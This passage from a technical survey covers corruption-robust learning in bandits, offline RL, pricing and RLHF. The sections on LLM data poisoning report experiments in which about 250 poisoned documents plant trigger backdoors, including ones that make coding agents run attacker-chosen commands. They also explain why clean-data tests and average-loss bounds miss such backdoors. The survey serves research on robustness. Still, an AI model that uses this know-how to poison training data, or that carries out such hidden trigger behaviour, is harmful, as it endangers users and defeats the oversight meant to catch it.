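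Suppose the true corruption, by the weak measure C∞, is 3,000. The copy with the guess 4,096 acts in an eighth of the rounds and encounters about 375 units of corruption, which is within its limit of 512. The copy with the guess 1,024 acts in half the rounds and encounters about 1,500, so its guarantee no longer holds. The learner still doesn't need to know C∞, because it drops this copy if corruption makes it fall behind, and keeping it otherwise does little harm.

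Comparing the copies adds regret, because the record of a copy that rarely acts is a noisy measure of its quality. Ignoring constants and the dimension, a copy that acts with probability q and has a correct guess is guaranteed regret of at most √(qT) + qC∞ on its own rounds. Dividing by q gives √(T/q) + C∞. When C∞ is above √T, the first copy with a correct guess has q of about √T/C∞, so the first term is √(C∞·√T), which is at most C∞. Comparing the copies therefore adds regret of only order C∞, and the total is of order √T + C∞, as it would be if the learner knew C∞.

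Wei and colleagues apply this to reinforcement learning with a finite table of states and actions, where the attacker may change both the rewards and the transitions between states. Ignoring its dependence on the size of the table, the regret over T episodes is of order √T + C∞, the best possible rate. Two earlier algorithms that did not need C∞ as an input had bounds with a term of order C∞². For a million episodes worth at most 1 each and C∞ = 1,000, that term alone equals the total reward available, while √T + C∞ is 2,000.

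For linear bandits whose set of actions changes from round to round, Wei and colleagues obtained a bound linear in C∞ only with a method that is too slow to run. As He and colleagues point out, their own confidence-weighted regression is fast and can serve as the base algorithm instead. The combination has regret of order d√T + dC∞ when C∞ is unknown, the same as their algorithm achieves when C∞ is known.

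If one policy beats every other by at least Δ, a longer version of the method improves the rate to min{√T, 1/Δ} + C∞. Comparing copies by itself adds about √T to the regret, so the learner has to stop relying on comparisons once it has a good candidate. It picks the policy played most often by the copy with the lowest guess, plays it in most rounds, and uses the rest to check that the alternatives are still worse. If the checks fail, it doubles its lowest guess and starts again. The bound contains a constant above 20 million, so it gives no useful guarantee for shorter runs.

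### Strong corruption: a threshold at √T

COBE relies on the attacker not knowing which copy will act. A strong attacker sees the action before choosing its corruption, so picking a copy at random no longer spreads the corruption evenly over the copies.

For linear bandits, He and colleagues propose the simpler approach of running their algorithm with a guess C̄ in place of C. If the true C is at most C̄, the regret is at most of order d√T + dC̄. If C is larger, their only guarantee is the trivial one that regret is at most of order T.

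Setting C̄ = √T gives regret of order d√T for every C up to √T. In this range, not knowing C raises regret by at most constant and logarithmic factors, because even on clean data no learner can guarantee regret below order d√T. With d = 10 and T = 100 million rounds, √T is 10,000 and the regret bound is about 200,000, or 0.002 per round.

Regret can rise sharply once the corruption budget exceeds about √T. He et al. prove that if an algorithm's regret on clean data is at most R in every environment, an attacker with a budget of order R/d can force regret proportional to T. For an algorithm that is near-optimal on clean data, R is about d√T, so the attacker needs a budget of about √T. The proof compares two environments with d separate arms and no random noise. The numbers below are for d = 10, T = 100 million and R = d√T = 100,000.

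1. In the first environment, arm 1 gives a reward of 1/4 and the other nine give 1/8. Each pull of a worse arm adds 1/8 to the regret, so the learner makes at most 8R = 800,000 such pulls on average.
2. At least one of the nine worse arms therefore gets at most 88,889 pulls on average. Call it arm B. With probability at least 1/2, the learner pulls it no more than 177,778 times, which is twice the average.
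3. In the second environment, everything is the same except that arm B gives 3/8 and is the best arm. Whenever the learner pulls it, the attacker lowers the reward to 1/8, at a cost of 1/4.
4. A budget of 44,444 pays for 177,778 such changes. If the learner would have made no more pulls of arm B than that in the first environment, it sees the same rewards in both and acts the same way in both.
5. In the second environment, every pull of another arm loses at least 1/8. With probability at least 1/2, the regret is therefore at least (100,000,000 − 177,778)/8, or about 12.5 million.

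A learner that knew C = 44,444 would have a regret bound of about 544,000, ignoring constants. It would keep trying the arms that look bad until the attacker no longer had enough budget to hide a good one. A learner that has to do well on clean data cannot do this, because the extra pulls would be wasted there. The attack needs little corruption because this learner performs well, and the sooner it gives up on arms that look bad, the fewer rewards the attacker has to change.

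This is consistent with the results for weak corruption. To be sure of hiding arm B from a randomized learner, a weak attacker must plan a change of 1/4 in every round. C∞ is then 25 million, and a bound linear in C∞ allows regret of at least that order.

### What a learner gains by giving up clean optimality

A learner can protect itself against more than √T of corruption by choosing a larger C̄. The table continues the example with d = 10 and 100 million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

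| Guess C̄ | Regret bound for every C up to C̄ | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (= √T) | 200,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 million | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.1 million | 0.101 |

In the second row, the learner accepts a clean regret of about T^(3/4) instead of d√T. It can then withstand ten times as much corruption and still have an average loss that tends to zero as T grows. The larger bound applies even if no corruption occurs, because the choice of C̄ adds dC̄ to the regret bound.

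This extra regret is unavoidable because, by the lower bound, any algorithm whose regret stays sublinear under corruption C must have a worst-case clean regret of at least order dC. The algorithm of He and colleagues therefore tolerates as much corruption as possible for a given level of clean regret, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

### A fixed dataset that fits two opposite worlds

In offline learning, even a small amount of corruption can make it impossible to adapt to an unknown corruption level. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves this with a two-armed dataset. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records. Treatment A was used in 100 of them and succeeded every time. Treatment B was used in the other 9,900 and succeeded half the time. Two explanations fit these records equally well.

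- The data are clean, and A always works.
- A never works, and an attacker changed all 100 failures into successes. This takes a contamination fraction of exactly 1%.

If the data are clean, choosing B loses 0.5 per patient, so a learner whose suboptimality tends to zero on clean data has to choose A. It then loses 0.5 per patient if the data are corrupt. By the theorem, for every ε up to 1/2, any such learner has a suboptimality of at least 1/2 in some corrupted environment, with probability at least 1/4. This holds even if the learner knows that ε is either 0 or 1%.

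A learner that knows ε has no such conflict, because its guarantee differs between the two worlds. Under partial coverage, the corruption term is of order √(κε), ignoring dimension and horizon, where κ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. In the corrupt world, B is best and κ is about 1.01, so at ε = 1% the term is about 0.1 and the learner should choose B. In a clean world where the learner still allows for 1% corruption, A is best, κ is 100 and the term is 1. The guarantee is then vacuous, so choosing B is consistent with it. If the learner knows that ε = 0, it chooses A. An agnostic learner would have to choose both A and B from the same records.

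### Why full coverage removes the conflict

More generally, suppose A makes up a share p of the records, B succeeds half the time, and the attacker can alter a fraction ε ≤ p of the whole dataset. The attacker can make A's true success rate of 1/2 − ε/(2p) look like 1/2 + ε/(2p). A learner that trusts the data then picks A and loses ε/(2p) in success rate. At ε = 1%, this loss is 0.5 if A makes up 1% of the records, 0.1 if it makes up 5%, and 0.01 if it makes up half.

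Under full coverage, the guarantee allows a loss of order ε/ξ, where ξ is the coverage of the least-covered direction. With two arms and p below one half, ξ is p, so trusting the data satisfies the guarantee in both worlds. The full-coverage algorithm in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* needs neither ε nor ξ as input, provided that the robust regression inside it does not need ε. The conflict arises under partial coverage because the guarantee there is stronger. It requires a small loss whenever the data cover the best policy well, even if they barely cover an alternative that looks better.

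A learner that can still run trials can improve its coverage by giving each treatment to half the patients. If an attacker corrupts 1% of the new records, it can shift treatment A's measured success rate by at most about 2 percentage points, so it can no longer make a useless treatment look perfect. An online method that the 2021 paper cites finds a policy with suboptimality of order √(κε) for any unknown ε, if it has an exploration policy with good coverage.

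However, exploration has to continue for long enough. In the lower bound of He and colleagues, the learner is free to explore, but it soon stops pulling arm B to keep its clean regret low. This choice leaves arm B with thin coverage, which the attacker exploits. A near-optimal bandit learner thus faces the same difficulty as an offline learner, except that it can improve its coverage by accepting more regret.

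Restating ε as a budget does not help the offline learner. Changing 100 outcomes from 0 to 1 uses 100 units of either a count budget or a magnitude budget, so "ε is 0 or 1%" becomes "C is 0 or 100". The attacker can turn each failure of A into a success as the hospital records it, without replacing whole records or reading the finished dataset. The budget of Ye and colleagues also allows this.

A constant budget limits which arms are at risk as the dataset grows. With C = 100 and a million records, an attacker can completely rewrite only arms with 100 records or fewer. But a large dataset can still contain such arms, and 100 successes out of 100 would persuade any learner that trusts clean data.

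### The price of not knowing C when setting prices

In some problems, a decision-maker can adapt to an unknown corruption level but does worse than if it knew the level. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) measures how much worse for a seller who sets a price for each arriving customer. The seller sees d features of the customer or product, and the customer's valuation is an unknown linear function of them. After posting a price, the seller learns only whether the customer bought. A price slightly below the valuation loses a little revenue, while a price slightly above it loses the whole sale. The attacker has a count budget and may falsify the seller's feedback in up to C rounds.

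If the seller knows C, regret is at most of order dC + d² log T, even if the attacker sees the price first. The algorithm stores past observations in separate groups and uses each group to predict the valuation. If at most C observations are wrong, at most C groups contain an error. With 2C + 1 groups, at least C + 1 contain no error, so the seller can safely post the (C + 1)-th largest of the groups' lower estimates. The actual algorithm uses more groups because early prices can also leave inaccurate observations in them.

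A seller who does not know C cannot decide how many groups to keep. The second algorithm keeps one group and tests it. It usually posts a price just below its prediction and occasionally one just above. A sale at the higher price, or no sale at the lower one, contradicts the prediction, so the seller discards the group and starts again. These tests sometimes lose a sale. At a confidence of 1 − 1/T, they add a term of order d log² T to the regret. This algorithm also requires the attacker to decide whether to attack a round before the seller draws the price.

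Castiglioni and Stradi prove that the extra term is unavoidable at this confidence, even if every customer has the same valuation. A seller who doesn't know the corruption level C cannot guarantee, with probability 1 − 1/T for every C, a regret of order C plus a term smaller than log² T.

1. In a clean world, the valuation is always 0.5. Every higher price loses a sale and adds 0.5 to the regret, so the seller can post only a small multiple of log² T such prices.
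2. In a corrupted world, the valuation is always 1. Only prices above 0.5 can reveal the difference.
3. Divide the rounds into stretches that each end nine times as late as they begin. Their number is of order log T, so at least one is likely to contain only a small multiple of log T high prices.
4. If that stretch begins after round s, the attacker falsifies the first s rounds and another s rounds drawn at random from the 8s rounds in the stretch. In these rounds it reports no sale at any price above 0.5. The total is C = 2s.
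5. If the random rounds happen to include every high price in the stretch, the seller sees the same answers as in the clean world. It posts low prices for at least 7.5s rounds and loses at least 0.5 each time, or 3.75s in total. This breaks the promise.
6. Because there are so few high prices, the random rounds include all of them with probability at least 1/√T. For large T, the promise therefore fails with a probability of about 1/(2√T), far above the permitted 1/T.

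The attacker in this proof chooses all its rounds in advance, without seeing the seller's random draws. The penalty for not knowing C is still modest compared with the earlier examples. For a million rounds, log T is about 14 and log² T is about 190. The proof leaves open whether a seller who accepts failure in 5% of runs could avoid the extra term. Both algorithms are impractical with many features because computation per round can grow like T^d.

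### Sharing one history between the guesses

COBE gives each copy only the data from its own rounds. This is a problem when the learner needs a separate model of every action, because a copy may need data about actions that the other copies rarely take. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for bandits with limited resources, such as an advertiser with a fixed amount of money. Each action yields a reward and uses up resources, and the attacker can falsify the records of both. If the records repeatedly show an expensive advertisement as cheap, the learner misjudges both the advertisement and how much money is left.

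Their method, Shared-Grid, fits one set of estimates to everything the learner has observed. Each guess at the corruption changes only the margins of error around these estimates, by an amount proportional to the guess divided by the number of observations. A guess of 1,000 therefore adds ten times as much to an action's margin as a guess of 100. Different guesses may lead to different recommended actions, which the learner compares as it goes. Because all the guesses share the same data, none requires observations that the learner never made. However, sharing the data also removes the advantage of COBE's random draws, because all the corruption enters the shared estimates.

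The guarantees are less complete than for ordinary bandits. If the learner has a valid upper limit C̄ on the corruption and its own choices produce informative data about each action, regret is of order √T + C̄, treating the dimension and similar quantities as fixed. If it must force exploration to get such data, the rate is T^(2/3) + C̄·T^(1/3). Without an upper limit, Wang and colleagues add separate regret terms for initialization and comparing guesses of the corruption level. To keep the √T rate for learning, the learner must also take the actions each guess recommends often enough, which is another coverage condition.

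One guarantee holds even when the learner does not know the corruption level. The learner's recorded spending never exceeds its limits, and its true spending exceeds them by at most the total corruption in the spending records.

The table compares these results with the bounds for a known corruption level, including Liu and colleagues' bound for a fixed set of actions. It leaves out constants and most logarithms, and the reinforcement learning row also leaves out the number of states and actions.

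| Setting | Attacker | Corruption level | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bandit, fixed actions | Weak | Known | Regret d√T + √d·C∞ |
| Linear bandit, changing actions | Weak | Unknown | Regret d√T + dC∞ |
| Reinforcement learning with a finite table | Weak | Unknown | Regret √T + C∞ |
| Linear bandit | Strong | Known | Regret d√T + dC |
| Linear bandit, near-optimal on clean data | Strong | Unknown | Regret d√T for C up to √T; regret can be linear in T above that order |
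| Linear bandit, tuned to a guess C̄ | Strong | Unknown | Regret d√T + dC̄ for C up to C̄ |
| Fixed dataset, full coverage | Sees all the data | Unknown | Suboptimality H³ε/ξ with unlimited data, if the regression is also agnostic |
| Fixed dataset, partial coverage | Sees all the data | Known | Suboptimality dH²√(κε) with unlimited data |
| Fixed dataset, partial coverage | Sees all the data | Unknown | None, for a learner that succeeds on all clean data |
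| Contextual pricing | Sees the price | Known | Regret dC + d² log T |
| Contextual pricing | Chooses rounds before the price | Unknown | Regret dC + d² log T + d log² T, with probability 1 − 1/T |
| Bandit with resource limits, informative data | Weak | Upper limit C̄ known | Regret √T + C̄ |
| Bandit with resource limits, informative data | Weak | Unknown | On clean data, regret √T plus the cost of comparing guesses |

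## Which measure fits real poisoning and faulty human feedback?

The right measure depends on how the amount of bad data grows with the dataset and on how freely the corrupted samples can be chosen. The table compares four sources of bad data using invented numbers.

| Source of bad data | Fitting measure | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of annotators are careless | Fraction, ε = 2% | 200 labels | 20,000 labels |
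| An attacker plants 250 documents | Count budget, C = 250 | 2.5% of the data | 0.025% |
| Bots click 1,000 times in one hour | Cumulative budget with free timing, C = 1,000 | 10% of the rounds | 0.1% |
| Every rating is 0.01 too high | Magnitude budget, C = 0.01n | C = 100 | C = 10,000 |

If 2% of a company's annotators are careless and the company assigns questions at random, each label has a 2% chance of coming from a careless annotator. This is Huber contamination with ε = 2%, and the number of bad labels grows in proportion to the number the company buys from the same workforce. If one careless annotator instead answers every question about tax law, ε may still be 2% overall, but it is 100% on that subject.

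An attacker who controls 250 web pages still controls only 250 when a developer collects a larger share of the web, so a count budget fits. A magnitude budget does not fit, because the difference between two documents has no natural limit.

The 1,000 fake clicks are only 0.1% of a million rounds, but they could be half of the first 2,000. A theorem that caps the corrupt share at every moment, like Niss and Tewari's, doesn't cover such a burst, but a budget theorem does. A bot that sees the advertisement before deciding whether to click is a strong attacker.

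As in the restaurant example, a fixed-fraction theorem does not cover a bias of 0.01 in every numerical rating. For yes-or-no labels, however, either measure works, because raising the chance of a "yes" by one percentage point has the same effect as changing about 1% of the labels from "no" to "yes".

### 250 documents at every size

The best evidence for a count budget comes from language models. Earlier studies of poisoned training text assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage or on the number of poisoned samples.

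The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, they trained models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

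The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as a success if it raised perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model on its standard dataset and 0.00016% for the largest model. The share fell by a factor of about 22 without weakening the attack.

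In the main runs, larger models also had more data, so their ability to learn from fewer examples could have offset the dilution. The runs with half and twice the text separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range. Souly and colleagues covered a wider range in their fine-tuning experiments, which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In the curves they fitted to these results, that number grows like log log n, which rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 over this range.

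The strength of a backdoor depends on later training as well as on the number of poisoned samples. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, in one fine-tuning test almost to nothing. In a simulated version of safety training, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly reduced a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training nearly removed one from a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic safety training. They also studied only a few simple behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more data.

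### A harder behaviour

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied the more complex case of agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor makes the agent run a command the attacker chose. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into agents. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

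When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the backdoor still worked after the clean stages. In the largest model, it worked on 10.5% of prompts when the trigger was a rare string and on 92.7% when the trigger was ordinary text that can occur in a user's request. With the ordinary trigger, it worked on 13.1% and 51.9% of prompts in the two smaller models. All three models were trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, so neither ε nor C explains why their rates differ.

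At lower poisoning rates, Hu and colleagues tested only the rare string, with one run per rate. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. The gibberish experiment had a much stronger effect with only 250 documents, so 250 is not a general constant. The comparison also depends on the unit of counting, because the 250 documents were longer and contained about 420,000 tokens in total, compared with about 500,000 in the 2,500. Hu and colleagues define the attacker's limit as a share of the training text, at most 0.1%. They kept the dataset at 100 billion tokens throughout, so the number and share of poisoned documents always changed together, and the results cannot show which of the two matters.

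### Why a small average loss leaves room for a backdoor

A backdoor attack that needs only a constant number of documents is compatible with error bounds of order C/n, which shrink as n grows. The bounds apply to the average error over all inputs, and the backdoor affects only a few of them.

Count each bad response as a loss of 1. Let b be a bound on the average excess loss, and let p be the probability that an input from the clean distribution contains the trigger. Compare the model with one that always gives the best response, so that the excess loss is never negative. If the model fails on a share f of triggered inputs, these failures add p·f to the average. The bound therefore guarantees only that

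f ≤ b/p.

Once p is smaller than b, the model may fail on every triggered input without violating the bound.

Suppose 250 of a million training examples are poisoned, and a theorem guarantees an average excess loss of at most b = C/n = 0.00025, ignoring constants and sampling error. If a fraction p of inputs contain the trigger, the failure rate on those inputs is at most b/p. When p is 1%, the failure rate is at most 2.5%. When p is one in 100,000, b/p is 25, so the theorem does not limit the failure rate at all. Failing on every input with the trigger would add only 0.00001 to the average loss, a twenty-fifth of b. Stating the contamination limit as ε = 0.025% instead of C = 250 gives the same b and the same result.

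The contamination among triggered examples shows why the backdoor is so cheap. The clean data contain about np of these examples, so the corrupt share among them is

C/(C + np).

In the example, 250 poisoned samples and about 10 clean ones contain the trigger, so the local contamination is 96%. Attackers exploit the same weakness in offline reinforcement learning when they concentrate on the least-sampled action. To bring the guaranteed failure rate down to 10%, the learner would need 250 million examples, including about 2,500 clean ones that contain the trigger.

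If the attacker invents a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text, p is zero, and adding clean data doesn't help because it contains no examples of how to respond to the trigger. This is one plausible reason why the number of poisoned documents needed in the experiments hardly depended on dataset size. The attacker can also type the trigger when the model is in use, so an input that is extremely rare under the clean distribution can occur as often as the attacker likes.

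The experiments neither contradict nor test the theorems, because Souly and colleagues used ordinary training rather than a robust learning algorithm, and no theorem discussed so far covers the training of a large language model. The results do challenge a threat model in which the attacker must poison more data as the dataset grows. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% of the training text would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as much as the 250 poisoned documents contained.

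### Clean performance follows the fraction

For average performance, the fraction remains the natural measure. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text in which a controlled fraction ε was corrupted. They measured perplexity on clean text but did not measure backdoors. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power of ε.

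In a smooth model with a well-defined optimum, that power should be 2. Poisoning moves the parameters by an amount of order ε, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only by order ε². At ε = 0.1%, ε² is one in a million. But in the actual language models, the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues show that rare, extreme examples in the data can produce such exponents.

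Other theoretical work uses one model to derive a backdoor's effects on both clean accuracy and attack success. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solve the case of a single artificial neuron that separates two groups of Gaussian data. A successful backdoor changes the neuron's accuracy on clean data only by order ε². *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) also finds that different quantities determine clean accuracy and the attack's success. A test on clean data can therefore easily miss a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, for instance, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks with poisoning and 58.3% without.

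However, the single-neuron model does not explain why a fixed number of poisoned documents with a fixed trigger is enough as the dataset grows. In that model, the trigger must become stronger as the poisoned share ε falls, in proportion to ε^(−1/4) if the neuron can adapt its features to the data and to ε^(−1/2) if it can't. If C stays fixed while the dataset grows a hundredfold, the required strength rises by a factor of about 3.2 in the first case and 10 in the second. Seddik and Seddik therefore show why adaptable networks are easier to attack.

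### A budget of flipped preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two outputs from a system is better. The system learns a reward function from these comparisons and then a policy with a high reward. Most of the theory assumes that the chance of preferring one output over the other depends on the difference between their rewards. Corruption can mean a wrong answer, a shifted probability or an altered record, and work from 2026 uses a different measure for each.

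*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses a count budget. In each of T episodes, a person compares the learner's behaviour with a fixed reference. A strong attacker sees the honest answer and may reverse it, at most C times in total. The learner must know an upper bound on C. For example, ten hijacked accounts with 100 votes each give C = 1,000.

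The learner is scored on the average reward in the worst share q of outcomes, such as the worst 5%, instead of on the average over all outcomes. When the learner knows how its actions change the environment, the regret is at most of order

d√(T/q) + dC/q,

leaving out logarithms, smaller terms and a factor for how strongly preferences respond to rewards. At q = 1 this is the familiar d√T + dC of linear bandits, and the method uses the same kind of confidence weights. For d = 10, a million episodes and C = 1,000, the average regret is about 0.02 per episode at q = 1 and 0.24 at q = 5%. The corruption term grows by a factor of 20 because an error that affects only the worst 5% of outcomes counts 20 times as much in their average.

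This bound does not protect against backdoors, even though it focuses on bad outcomes. Suppose a failure gives a reward of 0, every other outcome gives 1, and triggered inputs have a probability p below q. Failing on a fraction f of triggered inputs lowers the score by fp/q. The corruption term allows an average loss of dC/(qT), so f can be as large as dC/(pT). Because q cancels, the guarantee is as weak against rare triggers as it was for the ordinary average.

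Ni and Lai tested the method in a small simulation with 6,000 episodes and 20 flipped answers. Its average final regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 across four attacks, compared with 5,400 to 5,500 for a robust method without weights. A method that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret, but its confidence set stopped being valid. With 80 flips, the set failed to contain the true reward function throughout the run in all ten trials.

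An operator who can limit the number of false votes can use this bound to limit the total loss. If that number stays fixed as feedback accumulates, the average loss tends to zero.

### Several annotators with the same bias

A vote limit does not describe annotators who are all slightly biased. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures shifts in probability. In each episode, M sources compare the learner's behaviour with that of a reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the learner may differ from the ideal probability by a total of at most C over T episodes. If the ideal probability is 60% and a source's is 57%, the episode adds 0.03 to that source's total.

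If the learner knows how its actions affect the environment, the regret is of order

√(T/M) + C,

treating the dimension as fixed and leaving out logarithms. Regret here is measured in the probability of beating the reference policy. An unknown environment adds a term that more annotators cannot reduce, because they all judge the same behaviour.

The part of the regret due to random disagreement falls as the number of annotators M grows, but the part due to bias doesn't. Suppose policy A is preferred to the reference 51% of the time and policy B 50%, or the other way round. If every annotator is biased enough to favor each policy over the reference exactly half the time in both cases, no learner can tell which policy is better. Each annotator deviates by at most 0.01 per episode, or 10,000 over a million episodes. A learner that guesses loses 0.01 in about half the episodes, or about 5,000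 in total, even with a thousand annotators.

Adding annotators therefore helps as long as C is below about √(T/M). For a million episodes and 25 annotators, the threshold is 200, or an average bias of 0.0002 per answer. Above that, the operator's money is better spent on clearer instructions or other ways of reducing the shared bias. A constant bias of 0.01 makes C grow in proportion to T, so Shi and colleagues cannot guarantee that the average regret tends to zero.

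Ignoring the bias can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a standard method that treats all answers as unbiased has regret of order C√T. With C = 100 and T = 1,000,000 episodes, that is 100,000, compared with about 300 for their method with M = 25 annotators, ignoring constants. Their method needs an upper bound on C, but setting that bound to √(T/M) keeps the regret at order √(T/M) for every smaller C.

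### A corrupt share of a preference dataset

When the comparisons come as a finished dataset, a fraction is often easier to justify, for example by auditing a random sample. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lets an attacker inspect all n comparisons and rewrite any εn of them, including both the recorded behaviour and the answers. The paper does not use the budget of Ye and colleagues because that budget measures changes to rewards and next-state values, and is not well defined when the learner sees only preferences.

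Each comparison records the preferences of several agents, such as the drivers of different cars. The goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The score is the *Nash gap*, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

As with a single learner, the guarantee depends on coverage. Corruption adds a term to the gap that is almost proportional to ε under full coverage, and of order √ε if the data cover only an equilibrium and the ways a single agent can depart from it. Both methods need ε as an input and are generally too slow to run. A faster method keeps the √ε rate for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their actions.

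An operator whose audit supports a 1% limit on contamination can bound how much the agents would gain by deviating. Buying more comparisons of the same quality reduces only the sampling error in that bound. To lower the rest of the bound, the operator has to find cleaner data or collect comparisons of behaviour that the dataset barely covers.
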